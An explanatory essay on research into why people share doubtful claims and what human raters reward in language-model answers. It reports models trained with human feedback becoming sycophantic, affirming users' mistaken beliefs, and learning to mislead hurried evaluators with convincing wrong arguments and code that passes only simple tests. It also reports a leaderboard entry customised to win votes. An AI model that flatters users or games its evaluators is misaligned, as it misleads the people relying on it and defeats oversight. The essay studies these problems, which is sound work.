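Studies that define falsehood differently have had mixed results. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Pulido and colleagues found that people retweeted science-based information more than false information, and Cinelli and colleagues found no difference in how information from reliable and questionable sources spread across several platforms. In contrast, *A study on information disorders on social networks* (2023) found that false content about Chile's 2019 protests and the pandemic reached the same size in two hours that true content reached in six. That study traced cascades through replies, which made up only a fifth of the interactions, and people may reply to a falsehood to correct it.

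In the broadest recent study, *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025) analysed more than 10 million posts linking to news on X, BlueSky, Truth Social, Gab, GETTR, Mastodon and LinkedIn. Links to lower-quality sites were more common on right-leaning platforms, and news that matched a platform's dominant politics received more engagement. But when they compared posts by the same user, links to lower-quality sites received more engagement than links to higher-quality ones, even on left-leaning platforms.

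Comparing posts by the same user removes a major alternative explanation, that people who share low-quality news sources have more or keener followers. The sample also doesn't depend on fact-checkers picking out individual stories, which was the main weakness of the Twitter study. But the study rates websites rather than claims. A low-quality site can publish an accurate story under a lurid headline, so the result could reflect the headline. The finding suggests that users prefer the kind of material these sites publish, but not necessarily the false parts.

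Outrage may be one thing that material has in common. *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online* (McLoughlin and colleagues, 2024) combined data from Facebook and Twitter with two experiments. Misinformation sources provoked more outrage than trustworthy ones, and outrage helped misinformation spread at least as much as it helped trustworthy news. People were also more willing to share outrageous misinformation without reading it first. As in the goldfish example, where only vividness was rewarded, audiences can favor false stories without caring whether they are false, if audiences reward outrage and false stories contain more of it. The result also fits Robertson and colleagues' suspicion that anger matters more for sharing than for clicking.

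Half-truths may resurface even more often than falsehoods. Kauk, Kreysa and Schweinberger (2025), in *Large-scale analysis of fact-checked stories on Twitter*, studied how often stories returned, using about 2 million tweets on 123 stories. They counted the peaks in each story's history and fitted three models. In the first, the number of peaks rose or fell steadily with a story's truth rating. In the second, it was highest in the middle of the scale, where stories are partly true. The third combined both effects and fitted best. Partial truth predicted a story's return more strongly than falsehood did, and falsehood was not a statistically significant predictor on its own.

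Of the 123 stories, 92 counted as false, 22 as true and only nine as mixed, so the estimate for ambiguity is fragile. The statistical models also explained little of the variation between stories. Still, the result suggests that it is risky to classify answers as true or false and track only the false ones. If exaggerations and missing context attract people most, rewarding engagement could make answers more misleading while barely changing the number of plainly false statements.

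### How much false news people see

Even if false stories get a stronger response, they may be a small part of what people read. In 2020 Allen and colleagues estimated that fake news made up 0.15% of Americans' media diet, and Cordonier and Brest put the figure for people in France at 0.16% of their time online. In the French study, 61% of participants visited no unreliable source in 30 days. The 20 most popular fake election stories on Facebook in the last months of the 2016 campaign drew nearly nine million shares, reactions and comments. Watts and Rothschild calculated that if each of Facebook's 1.5 billion users had reacted to just one thing a week, these would have made up 0.042% of the total.

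A few people also share most of the fake news. AAAS's *Studied on social media*, a news release from the publisher of Science, describes a study of more than 660,000 American voters on Twitter. Just over 2,000 of them, or about 0.3%, spread 80% of the fake news during the 2020 presidential election.

The low totals are compatible with a preference for false stories. If one post in a thousand is false and people share false posts 70% more often, false posts will still make up only 0.17% of shares. Total exposure also depends on how much false material is available and who sees it.

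The same release describes research on Facebook posts about vaccines, which found that factual but misleading content increased vaccine hesitancy 46 times as much as the falsehoods that fact-checkers had flagged. The flagged falsehoods were more persuasive per view, but far fewer people saw them.

### What carries over to training

For a model developer, how often the model gives a false answer matters much more than the total amount of false news in the world. On a hard question, the model's rate of false answers can be far above 0.15%. The difference the Twitter research found in how people respond to false and true claims might carry over to a model's answers.

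Suppose a model answers a question falsely 20% of the time, and developers retrain it on its own answers in proportion to how often people share them. If people share the false answers 70% more often, the odds of a false answer rise from 0.25 to 0.425, which raises the share of false answers from 20% to 30%. A second round would raise it to 42%. This can happen without any answer going viral, because repeated training compounds the preference for false answers much as repeated sharing does.

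The 70% figure should not be used in a real forecast. Vosoughi and colleagues compared different stories about different subjects, whereas preference training usually compares answers to the same question. None of these studies tested whether people were more likely to share a true or a false version of the same story. The researchers also did not record who saw each tweet, so they used followers and retweets to infer how often people who saw a tweet responded to it. Twitter's choices about what to display could explain part of the gap.

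Very few users who see a story retweet it, too. *Detecting False Rumors from Retweet Dynamics on Social Media* reports that, on average, 0.27% of a user's followers retweet. If 0.2% of followers shared a true story and 0.34% shared a false one, the false story's sharing rate would be 70% higher, yet more than 99% of followers would have shared neither. A model trained on shares would learn from that active minority, and a few enthusiasts could dominate the signal. Paid raters who must choose between two answers give a verdict every time, so the preferences of people who rarely share would count for more.

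Finally, some people may retweet a story they doubt because it would be fascinating if it were true.

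## Why people share claims they doubt, 2021 onward

In August 1835 the New York Sun began a series of articles about life on the moon. It credited the discoveries to the astronomer John Herschel, then working in South Africa, and described beavers that walked on two legs and people with the wings of bats. Philip Hone, a former mayor of New York, could not tell whether to believe it and wrote in his diary that "if this account is true, it is most enormously wonderful."

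Altay, de Araujo and Mercier (2021) studied why people share news they think may be inaccurate. They argued that people don't always do this by mistake, because some news would be interesting enough if true to make up for the doubt. They called this quality *interestingness-if-true*, meaning how interesting a claim would be if it were certainly true, regardless of how plausible it is.

### Interestingness-if-true

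The idea comes from relevance theory, an account of communication by Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson. In this theory, information is more relevant to someone the more it changes what they can conclude and the less effort it takes to understand. The story of winged people on the moon would have changed what readers could conclude about astronomy, religion and much else, but those conclusions were worthless if the story was false. A reader who couldn't tell whether it was true had to weigh how much it would matter against how likely it was.

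Altay and colleagues ran three preregistered experiments in which 904 participants rated the accuracy of true and false news items, how interesting each item would be if true, and how willing they were to share it. The words "if true" matter because someone who thinks a story is false may call it boring for that reason. A plain question about interest, like the one Google's raters answered for LaMDA, therefore mixes a claim's appeal with belief in it. The conditional question separates the two, and the answers to it differed from ratings of plain interest and of accuracy.

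How interesting people thought a story would be if true explained 14% of the variance in their willingness to share it (a correlation of about 0.37), and how accurate they thought it was explained 6% (about 0.24). Even added together, these leave about four fifths of the variance unexplained. Participants rated the false news as less accurate than the true news but more interesting if true. They were still slightly more willing to share the true news, so the extra interest of the false stories made up for only part of their implausibility.

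That last result is the opposite of the Twitter finding that false stories got more retweets. The experiments measured what people said they would share, and people may describe themselves as more careful than they are. The percentages also depend on which headlines the researchers chose. If every headline had been about equally plausible, accuracy would have explained almost none of the variation, however much people cared about it. The false headlines may also be unusually interesting, for the same reason that fact-checked rumours may be unusually viral.

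### Distraction as a rival explanation

In *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2021) proposed that people share false news mainly because they aren't thinking about accuracy. They showed 36 headlines from social media, half of them false, to 1,015 Americans who used Facebook or Twitter and would consider sharing political news. One group judged whether each headline was accurate, and another said whether they would consider sharing it.

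| Difference between headlines | Judged accurate | Would consider sharing |
|---|---|---|
| True compared with false | 55.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Favourable to own party compared with unfavourable | 10.1 points | 19.3 points |

A false headline said that more than 500 migrants had been arrested wearing suicide vests. Only 15.7% of the Republicans asked about its accuracy judged it accurate, but 51.1% of those asked about sharing it said they would consider doing so. The two groups came from the same population and saw the same headlines, so a developer who trained a model on the accuracy answers would get a strong signal about truth, while one who used the sharing answers would get hardly any.

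When Pennycook and colleagues asked a separate sample what mattered in deciding what to share, people put accuracy well above whether a story was interesting, surprising, funny or politically agreeable. The researchers took these answers as sincere. In their view, social media draws people's attention to other things, such as pleasing followers, and they forget to apply a standard they hold.

To test this, they used an *accuracy prompt*, a message that makes people think about accuracy without telling them which stories are false. Participants first rated the accuracy of a single non-political headline and then said which of 24 others they would share. The prompt reduced willingness to share false headlines by about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1 and did not change willingness to share true ones. If people knowingly put other things ahead of accuracy, it should have made no difference. Rating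 how funny a headline was had no such effect.

Another experiment, with 710 people, estimated how much each cause contributes. Some participants judged the accuracy of every headline immediately before deciding whether to share it, and the researchers compared them with a group that only made the sharing decision. Of every 100 times that the comparison group would have shared a false headline:

- about 51 disappeared when people judged accuracy first, which the researchers put down to inattention;
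- about 33 remained because people thought the headline was accurate;
- about 16 remained even though people had judged it inaccurate.

The last figure probably underestimates how often people knowingly share doubtful claims. Someone who has just told a researcher that a headline is false may be embarrassed to say they would share it anyway. A yes-or-no judgement also leaves out degrees of doubt. Someone who thinks a story has a 55% chance of being true may call it accurate, then share it mainly because it would be extraordinary if true.

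The experiments were also better at testing political loyalty than interest. Pennycook and colleagues balanced their headlines by party and compared the weight people gave to accuracy with the weight they gave to partisanship. Altay and colleagues' explanation is partly compatible with theirs, because people who aren't thinking about accuracy must still be attending to something, which may well be how interesting the claim would be if true. But if distraction is the main cause, a reminder about accuracy should remove much of the problem, whereas most of it should remain if people are trading accuracy for interest.

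### How much accuracy prompts change

Altay and colleagues' data included a version of an accuracy prompt, which had a weak effect. In *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?*, Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden (2021) independently repeated an earlier experiment by Pennycook's group on COVID-19 headlines. The prompt had no detectable effect on the first 701 participants. After the team recruited 882 more, as their plan required, the combined data showed an effect about half as large as the original. By one Bayesian measure, the data were only 1.7 times as likely with a working prompt as with an ineffective one.

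Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach*, replied with every relevant experiment their group had run from 2017 to 2020, including unpublished ones. Across 20 experiments and 26,863 people, accuracy prompts reduced the average intention to share false headlines by about 10%, from 0.341 to 0.309 on a scale from 0 to 1. The change for true headlines, from 0.396 to 0.404, was not statistically significant. They also report a 72% improvement in discernment, the gap between people's intentions to share true and false headlines. Both percentages are correct, and the second is larger because the gap was small to begin with, rising from 0.055 to 0.095.

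Supporters and critics of accuracy prompts then ran a joint analysis. *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines* (2024) pooled 21 studies with 27,828 people to settle whether prompts work on American conservatives. The prompts improved conservatives' discernment in all 70 versions of the analysis. Results outside the United States are less consistent. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, describes a 16-country study. Prompts improved sharing intentions in some countries but not in those where people believed more misinformation, since a reminder to think about accuracy can't help someone who thinks the false story is true.

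The effects on real sharing are even smaller. *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (2024) reports randomised trials that used advertisements to remind people to think about accuracy, including one trial with 33 million Facebook users. According to *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*, people who had shared misinformation before shared 2.6% less of it on Facebook in the hour after the advertisement, and up to 6.3% less on Twitter. Many users probably scrolled past without reading, so these figures measure the effect of showing the advertisements better than the effect of thinking about accuracy.

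The evidence supports a real but small effect, which fits a mixture of the two explanations. Some people share false stories because nothing made them stop and think, but a light reminder reduces the intention to share them by only about a tenth. The remaining intention comes partly from honest error, partly from habit or loyalty, and partly from the trade that Altay and colleagues describe.

Training a model directly on these averages would make it slightly more accurate. In the earlier example, a model gave false answers 20% of the time, and retraining it in proportion to the Twitter estimate raised that share to 30%. With the intentions that Pennycook and Rand report, the share would fall to about 18%, or 16% with the prompt. The danger comes from particular false claims that are much more interesting than the truth, which an average over many headlines hides.

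### When appeal and accuracy conflict

A simple score shows when such a claim would win. A claim's appeal is its interestingness-if-true, on a scale from 1 to 7, multiplied by its perceived plausibility, the probability the judge gives to its being true. Suppose a user asks a chatbot what is on the moon, and the chatbot can give one of three answers: a dull true one (dust, rock and craters), a false one (a secret military base), or a vivid true one (a pair of golf balls that the astronaut Alan Shepard hit there in 1971). The ratings in this example are invented.

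| Answer | Interest if true | Perceived plausibility | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dull and true | 3 | 0.95 | 2.85 |
| False, to a credulous judge | 7 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| False, to a careful judge | 7 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Vivid and true | 5 | 0.9 | 4.5 |

A credulous judge prefers the false answer about a secret base to the plain, true one about craters, while a careful judge prefers the craters. Both prefer the vivid, true answer about golf balls to either of these. Rewarding appeal therefore conflicts with accuracy when judges miss the falsehood and vivid true answers are also scarce.

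Both conditions are matters of degree. The secret base beats the craters whenever its perceived plausibility is above 2.85/7, or about 0.41, but it beats the golf balls only above 4.5/7, or about 0.64. A falsehood therefore has to be more believable to beat a better true answer. A small increase in doubt may not change which answer wins. If a reminder lowered the credulous judge's estimate from 0.5 to 0.45, the secret base would still beat the craters by 3.15 to 2.85.

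The same score can include distraction. Raise plausibility to a power *a* between 0 and 1 that stands for how much attention the judge pays to it:

appeal = interest if true × plausibility^*a*

At *a* = 1 this is the original score. At *a* = 0 plausibility has no effect, and the most interesting claim scores highest, however absurd the judge would find it on reflection. At *a* = 0.5 even the careful judge slightly prefers the secret base to the craters, by 3.13 to 2.92, although the golf balls still score highest at 4.74. Judges can therefore fail to penalise a false claim because they don't recognise that it is false, or because they don't use that knowledge when scoring.

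The product is a simplification. It implies that a claim everyone knows is false has no appeal, yet people forward absurd stories as jokes or to mock whoever believed them. It also leaves out the consequences of being caught spreading a falsehood, which matter more to a newspaper or a doctor than to an anonymous account. Perceived plausibility can also change. Altay and colleagues' participants rated news as more accurate when they had seen it before, so a claim that spreads because it is interesting can become more believable as it spreads.

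### Whether experts escape the problem

If careless judges cause the conflict, experts with time to think should avoid it. Science offers a test, because researchers judge one another's claims and other teams later check some of them. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, used results from three projects that repeated experiments from leading journals. The repeats found a significant effect in the original direction for 39% of the psychology experiments, 61% of the economics experiments and 62% of the social science experiments from Nature and Science.

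For 80 of these papers, experts had also bet in advance on whether the results would replicate, in markets where the price of a bet serves as an estimate of that probability. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found that papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations in total than those that succeeded, or about 16 more a year. The gap did not close after the failures became public, and only 12% of the later citations that the researchers checked acknowledged the failure.

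The experts' bets predicted fairly well which findings would fail, and the papers they doubted most also had more citations. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that editors and reviewers apply lower standards to a paper when its results are more interesting. If so, the people whose job is to check papers also trade plausibility for interest. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy acknowledge that they could not test this explanation, because they didn't see the papers that journals rejected and had no separate measure of how interesting each paper was.

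The finding became more exciting and less accurate as it spread. A news release, UC San Diego's *A New Replication Crisis*, repeated the paper's ambiguous phrase that replicable papers "are cited 153 times less". Horizons' *Non-replicable work is gaining more citations* (2021) then reported that researchers had cited the failed papers "over 150 times more often", turning a difference of 153 citations into a ratio. The average paper in the underlying data had 438 citations, so the true gap is about a third of that average.

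In *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?*, Raff (2022) disputed the finding. The original analysis used a Poisson model, which assumes that the variance of a count equals its mean. But the citation counts had a mean of 438 and a variance of 504,639, because a few papers collect thousands of citations. Raff ran six alternative analyses, and none showed an advantage for papers that failed to replicate. In a further model, which tracked citations by year and treated each field separately, there was no relationship in psychology, economics or social science, while reproducible papers had more citations in medicine and machine learning.

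The objection to the Poisson model is weaker than it looks, because Serra-Garcia and Gneezy used robust standard errors, which allow for extra variation. The choice of papers matters more. Raff found 139 papers in the data instead of 80 and could not work out why. The reason may be that betting markets covered only some of the psychology experiments. The three projects repeated 139 experiments: 100 from psychology, 18 from economics and 21 from Nature and Science. Counting only the 41 psychology experiments with betting markets reduces the total to 80. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy report similar results with nearly all the psychology papers included, but they acknowledge that within psychology alone the gap is small and not significant. The result therefore depends on a few dozen papers, some of them in journals with very high citation counts.

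Larger samples don't show that findings that fail to replicate attract extra citations. *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators* (2022) analysed 190 studies, mostly from psychology, that researchers had tried to replicate, and found that citations did not predict which replications would succeed. The data were about 13 times as likely if citations and replication success were unrelated as if they were related. In a subset of 100 studies, findings that researchers had rated as more surprising tended to replicate less often, as the trade-off between interest and plausibility would predict, but the evidence was inconclusive.

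Scientists gradually cite a paper less after it fails to replicate. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, compared the citations of 228 papers after a failed replication with the number predicted from their earlier citation trend. The papers averaged 20.8 citations a year, 14% below the predicted 24.1, and the gap grew with time. Other changes in the field could explain part of the decline.

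It remains doubtful that researchers cite unreliable findings more than reliable ones. But in most of these fields citations do not favour reliable findings either, and a signal unrelated to truth gives no protection when falsehoods have some other advantage. Experts' bets on the same papers did help predict which findings would hold up. Bettors profit only if a finding holds up, whereas researchers may cite a paper because it is new, famous or useful to argue with. Expertise helped much more when experts judged whether a claim was true than when the measure was how much attention the claim received. Raters who compare a model's answers are asked which is better, a question that falls somewhere between truth and attention, and they often miss the errors.

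## What human raters reward in a model's answers, 2022 onward

In OpenAI's 2022 results for InstructGPT, training on raters' preferences had mixed effects on accuracy. The company compared the finished model with an earlier version trained only to imitate example answers. The share of truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA roughly doubled, from 21% to 41%. But in tasks where every fact should have come from a supplied text, the rate of *fabrication*, meaning adding unsupported factual claims, rose from 8% to 17%.

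Since 2023 researchers have tried to measure how much each feature of an answer counts in raters' verdicts.

### Agreement with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from a public dataset made by Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Crowdworkers had already picked the more helpful answer in each pair. GPT-4 then compared the answers on 23 features, such as how truthful and empathetic they were and whether they matched the user's beliefs. Each feature f scored +1 if answer A had more of it, −1 if answer B did and 0 if there was no difference. The researchers estimated the weights w that best predicted the crowdworkers' choices:

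P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w1 f1 + w2 f2 + … + w23 f23)))

Developers use the same curve to fit a reward model. Here the score is a weighted sum of named features, so the weights show how much each feature affects it. The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices in held-out test pairs, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the features that best predicted which answer raters preferred. Truthfulness, as GPT-4 judged it, also helped. No feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. If each of these two had a six-point effect, raters would be as likely to choose a false answer that agrees with the user as a true one that disagrees, other things being equal.

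Some of that agreement was justified, because users are often right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore used an automated grader to judge both how far an answer sided with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. They applied it to three datasets, including the Anthropic one. The table shows how often the preferred answer was more agreeable than the alternative.

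| Dataset | Who chose | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Crowdworkers playing the user | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public voting site | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. The preference was often strongest when the user made a valid point. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 percentage points. Anthropic's crowdworkers favoured it by 3 points, and the Community Alignment annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who worked at Meta, conclude that these results weaken the simple explanation that raters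 teach models to flatter.

A slight preference in the data can become a strong one in the model. A 59% win rate corresponds to a gap of about 0.36 in a reward model's score. If a reward model gave agreement a bonus of that size, training with the penalty strength β at 0.1 would multiply the odds of an agreeing answer by exp(3.6), or nearly 40, unless something else in the reward opposed it. It is therefore useful to examine cases where agreement and truth conflict directly.

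### Convincing falsehoods against corrections

Sharma and colleagues compared truthful and sycophantic replies to 266 misconceptions. In each case, a user stated the misconception and asked for a comment. The researchers prepared three replies: a bare correction, a correction that explained why the user was wrong, and a sycophantic reply that argued for the misconception. To make the sycophantic reply as convincing as possible, they generated 4,096 attempts and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

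The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, it usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, although on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still scored higher 45% of the time. A true answer may therefore score below a false one because it explains too little.

Human crowdworkers also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. They had no internet access, and they were not the people who held the mistaken belief. When they preferred a false reply, it must have been because it sounded right, since it could not have flattered them. The experiment is therefore better evidence about persuasive falsehoods than about people's wish to hear that they are correct.

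When the researchers used the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an ordinary model, two forms of sycophancy decreased. But other measures of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, including how much the model's feedback on a text depended on whether the user liked it. Sycophancy was already present before this training, so raters' preferences cannot be its only source.

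A harder test used answers from a model that the researchers had told to be sycophantic. Claude 2's reward model selected the best of 4,096 answers, and for the most difficult misconceptions about 75% of its selections were sycophantic. A judge that always preferred the truth would have reduced that to about 25%, so the reward model often chose a sycophantic answer when a truthful one was available. It selected fewer sycophantic answers when the conversation began with a request for truthful ones, which suggests that part of the problem was what it had been trained to score.

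### Confident answers and missed errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to score 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from 1 to 5 by any criteria they thought important. A second group checked the same texts for ten kinds of error. Refusing to answer lowered the overall score most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

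First impressions also affected how crowdworkers checked facts. When the researchers included texts that answered a different prompt, the crowdworkers marked them as less factual, although being off topic doesn't make a statement false.

In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to write either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or cautiously and with uncertainty. They counted the factual errors in a sample of the texts and compared their counts with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers missed errors, especially in the assertive texts. By the researchers' count, cautious texts contained fewer errors than ordinary ones, apparently because they were shorter and made fewer claims, but the crowdworkers thought they contained more.

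Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality scores. The correlation alone doesn't establish that assertiveness raised the scores, because good answers may simply sound more assured. The experiment with hidden instructions is stronger evidence because the researchers changed the tone on purpose, but they also supplied the standard of truth themselves and acknowledged that it was not strictly unbiased. Their evidence that preference training makes models more assertive is even weaker. It rests mainly on Meta's Llama 2, which was trained on large amounts of human preference data and was more assertive than other models with the same rated quality.

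Later work suggests that a model's assurance can grow without a matching change in how likely it rates its answer to be true. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) had models rate each answer on *belief*, or how likely it was to be correct, and *commitment*, or how firmly they could defend it if challenged. In 78% of comparisons between two deceptive answers, people said they would be more likely to follow the one with higher commitment.

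The researchers then fine-tuned a model on nearly 22,000 scenarios in which the target answer was the unethical option. Its commitment to deceptive answers could rise without a matching rise in belief. They call this preference fine-tuning, but the model was imitating set answers, and no rater or reward model scored it. The result shows that training can create this gap, but not that human ratings do. A model's report of its own belief also may not describe what it has learned.

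### Training against hurried raters

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward training would lead a model to exploit the errors that raters miss, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one task, the model answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments) by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote a computer program. People then had three minutes to judge whether each answer was right and ten minutes to judge each program, and they were paid more for correct judgements.

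The researchers trained the question-answering model with two reward models, one fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments and one fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on simple tests of their own.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted as right |
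|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. An error rate of 58.5% is worse than the 50% expected from tossing a coin. After training, the question-answering model's invented quotations and statistics looked more plausible, and its arguments for wrong options contradicted themselves less often. In one programming example, the trained model's code passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's code was easier to read and find errors in, and it passed 58.3% of the full set.

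*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* became a standard citation for the claim that preference training teaches models to mislead. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The reward models for the reading task received the question, the two options and the argument, but not the passage. They could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The language model received only the beginning of the passage, which was not enough to settle the question in about 86 to 88% of cases.

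Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with Chatbot Arena votes as the reward, but gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model, and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original training had produced no improvement. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from having the full passages.

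They reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study, so the measurements of evaluators' mistakes still stand. The evaluators worked under demanding conditions, though, because they had three minutes and a passage of 5,000 tokens takes about a quarter of an hour to read. Together, the papers suggest that training improves whatever makes an argument persuasive when the reward can't depend on the facts, but that a reward learned from ordinary people's votes can make a model considerably more accurate when raters can see the facts.

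### What people like in a conversation

Users have more reason than paid raters to want agreement, because they judge answers about their own lives, while paid raters usually judge answers to somebody else's question. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 language models on requests for advice and descriptions of questionable behaviour. The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 posts where members of a Reddit forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

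The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their past with a model that either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. Those whose actions were endorsed became 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship.

Across the experiments, participants also rated the endorsing answers about 9 to 15% higher in quality. In the live chat and one of the other experiments, they reported 6 to 9% more trust in the model and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it. A developer who trained on any of these measurements would reward the answers that most distorted people's judgement. However, people who say they would return may not do so, and because the study had no neutral condition, it can't separate the effect of rewarding agreement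 from that of punishing criticism.

One of the experiments also varied the tone. A warm, human-like style had no significant effect on rated quality, but endorsement did. People apparently responded more to whose side the answer took than to how friendly it sounded.

People may learn more from answers they like less. Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, describes an experiment by Hall and Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with one of three chatbots. People enjoyed the chatbot that agreed with them more and were keener to use it again, but those who talked to one that challenged them felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and worked through their own thinking in more depth. The third, a popular chatbot with no special instructions, had much the same effects as the agreeing one.

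That last result matches what *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found in 30 decision tasks. In response to standard opening messages, an ordinary chatbot gave more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it in 24 tasks, and the reverse in two. It flattered the user in 29 tasks and criticised them in none.

Making a chatbot more agreeable than it already is may not improve its ratings. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one model four sets of instructions and tested each version on TruthfulQA while a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer. Accuracy was 81.9% when the instructions put accuracy before agreement, 59.6% with no special instructions and 8.7% when they called for strong agreement. In separate studies, about 400 people used one of the versions to discuss policy or get feedback on emails. They rated the most accurate version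 less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but they rated the two sycophantic versions no higher than the ordinary model.

The accuracy scores come from TruthfulQA conversations that participants never saw, so participants did not knowingly choose falsehood over truth. They may have disliked being contradicted about a four-day working week, a topic with no correct answer. The gap between the accuracy scores and the participants' ratings shows only that approval is a poor guide to how a model behaves under pressure.

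Users can also fail to notice that a chatbot is misleading them. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices worked on technical problems with chatbots that were high or low in sycophancy and rated both kinds equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable. Some attributed the differences they did notice to how they had phrased their questions, and raters who blame themselves for a bad answer will not give it a lower rating.

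### Models trained to be warm

Developers may also train models to be pleasant directly, rather than through ratings. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher retrained five models to sound warmer and compared each with its original. The Oxford Internet Institute (2026), where the three work, reports that the warm versions were significantly more likely to make factual errors and to agree with false beliefs. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) adds that the warm versions were particularly likely to validate a mistaken belief when the user disclosed a vulnerability. OpenAI had a related problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o for being too flattering.

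The loss of accuracy is surprising because the instructions for rewriting answers in a warmer style called for preserving "all factual details, technical accuracy, and core content" while adding empathy, reassurance and informal language. The instructions appear in an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025).

Ibrahim and colleagues also trained models to be cold, a kind of comparison the karma experiment lacked. PsyPost's *Training AI chatbots to be warm and empathetic* reports that the cold models stayed as accurate as the originals, so warmth itself seems to cause the loss of accuracy. One possible reason is that, in the text models learn from, people rarely correct someone they are comforting, so a model that learns to sound comforting also learns not to correct people.

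Ratings would cause this damage only if raters rewarded warmth, and Cheng and colleagues' result on tone gives some reason to doubt that they reward it strongly. More generally, the experiment suggests that a developer who rewards something harmless can also end up with a less accurate model.

### Public votes and leaderboards

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, is a public contest between models, judged by people's preferences. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site calculates scores from the votes with the same kind of formula that developers use for reward models, but fits one score per model instead of one per answer. A 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, and a 100-point lead means winning 64% of votes.

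The method can rank models that have never been compared directly, because the odds multiply. If model A beats model B by 2 to 1 and B beats model C by 3 to 1, the formula predicts that A would beat C by 6 to 1, or 86% of the time. Wen and colleagues point out that companies use such scores to evaluate, train and advertise their models, although the votes often come from untrained, anonymous people who may spend about a minute on them.

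Voters may favour long or neatly formatted answers whatever they contain. In August 2024 the site introduced *style control*, which adds a term for style to the formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sA − sB + w × d)))

Here sA and sB are the models' scores, d is the measured difference in style between the two answers, and w is how much voters value that difference. The site used such terms for length, headings, lists and bold type, and length had by far the largest effect.

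Suppose model B beats model A in 60% of votes, which puts it 70 points ahead, and B's answers are always twice as long as A's. If votes across the whole site show that doubling an answer's length raises its odds of winning by half, then length alone accounts for B's lead. Adjusting for length gives the two models equal scores.

Style control can take away credit a model deserved, because a longer answer sometimes wins by including a fact the shorter one left out. It also corrects only for the features it measures, such as length and layout. Two answers that match on those can still differ in flattery, confidence or truth, so an exciting false claim would keep any advantage it had with raters.

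In April 2025 Meta announced that Llama 4 Maverick had scored 1417, second on the leaderboard. The entry was an experimental chat version customised to appeal to voters, and it differed from the model that Meta released for download. The site's operators published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, in which it often gave long, enthusiastic answers full of emojis. They said Meta should have made the customisation clearer. When the released version entered the ranking, it placed around 30th.

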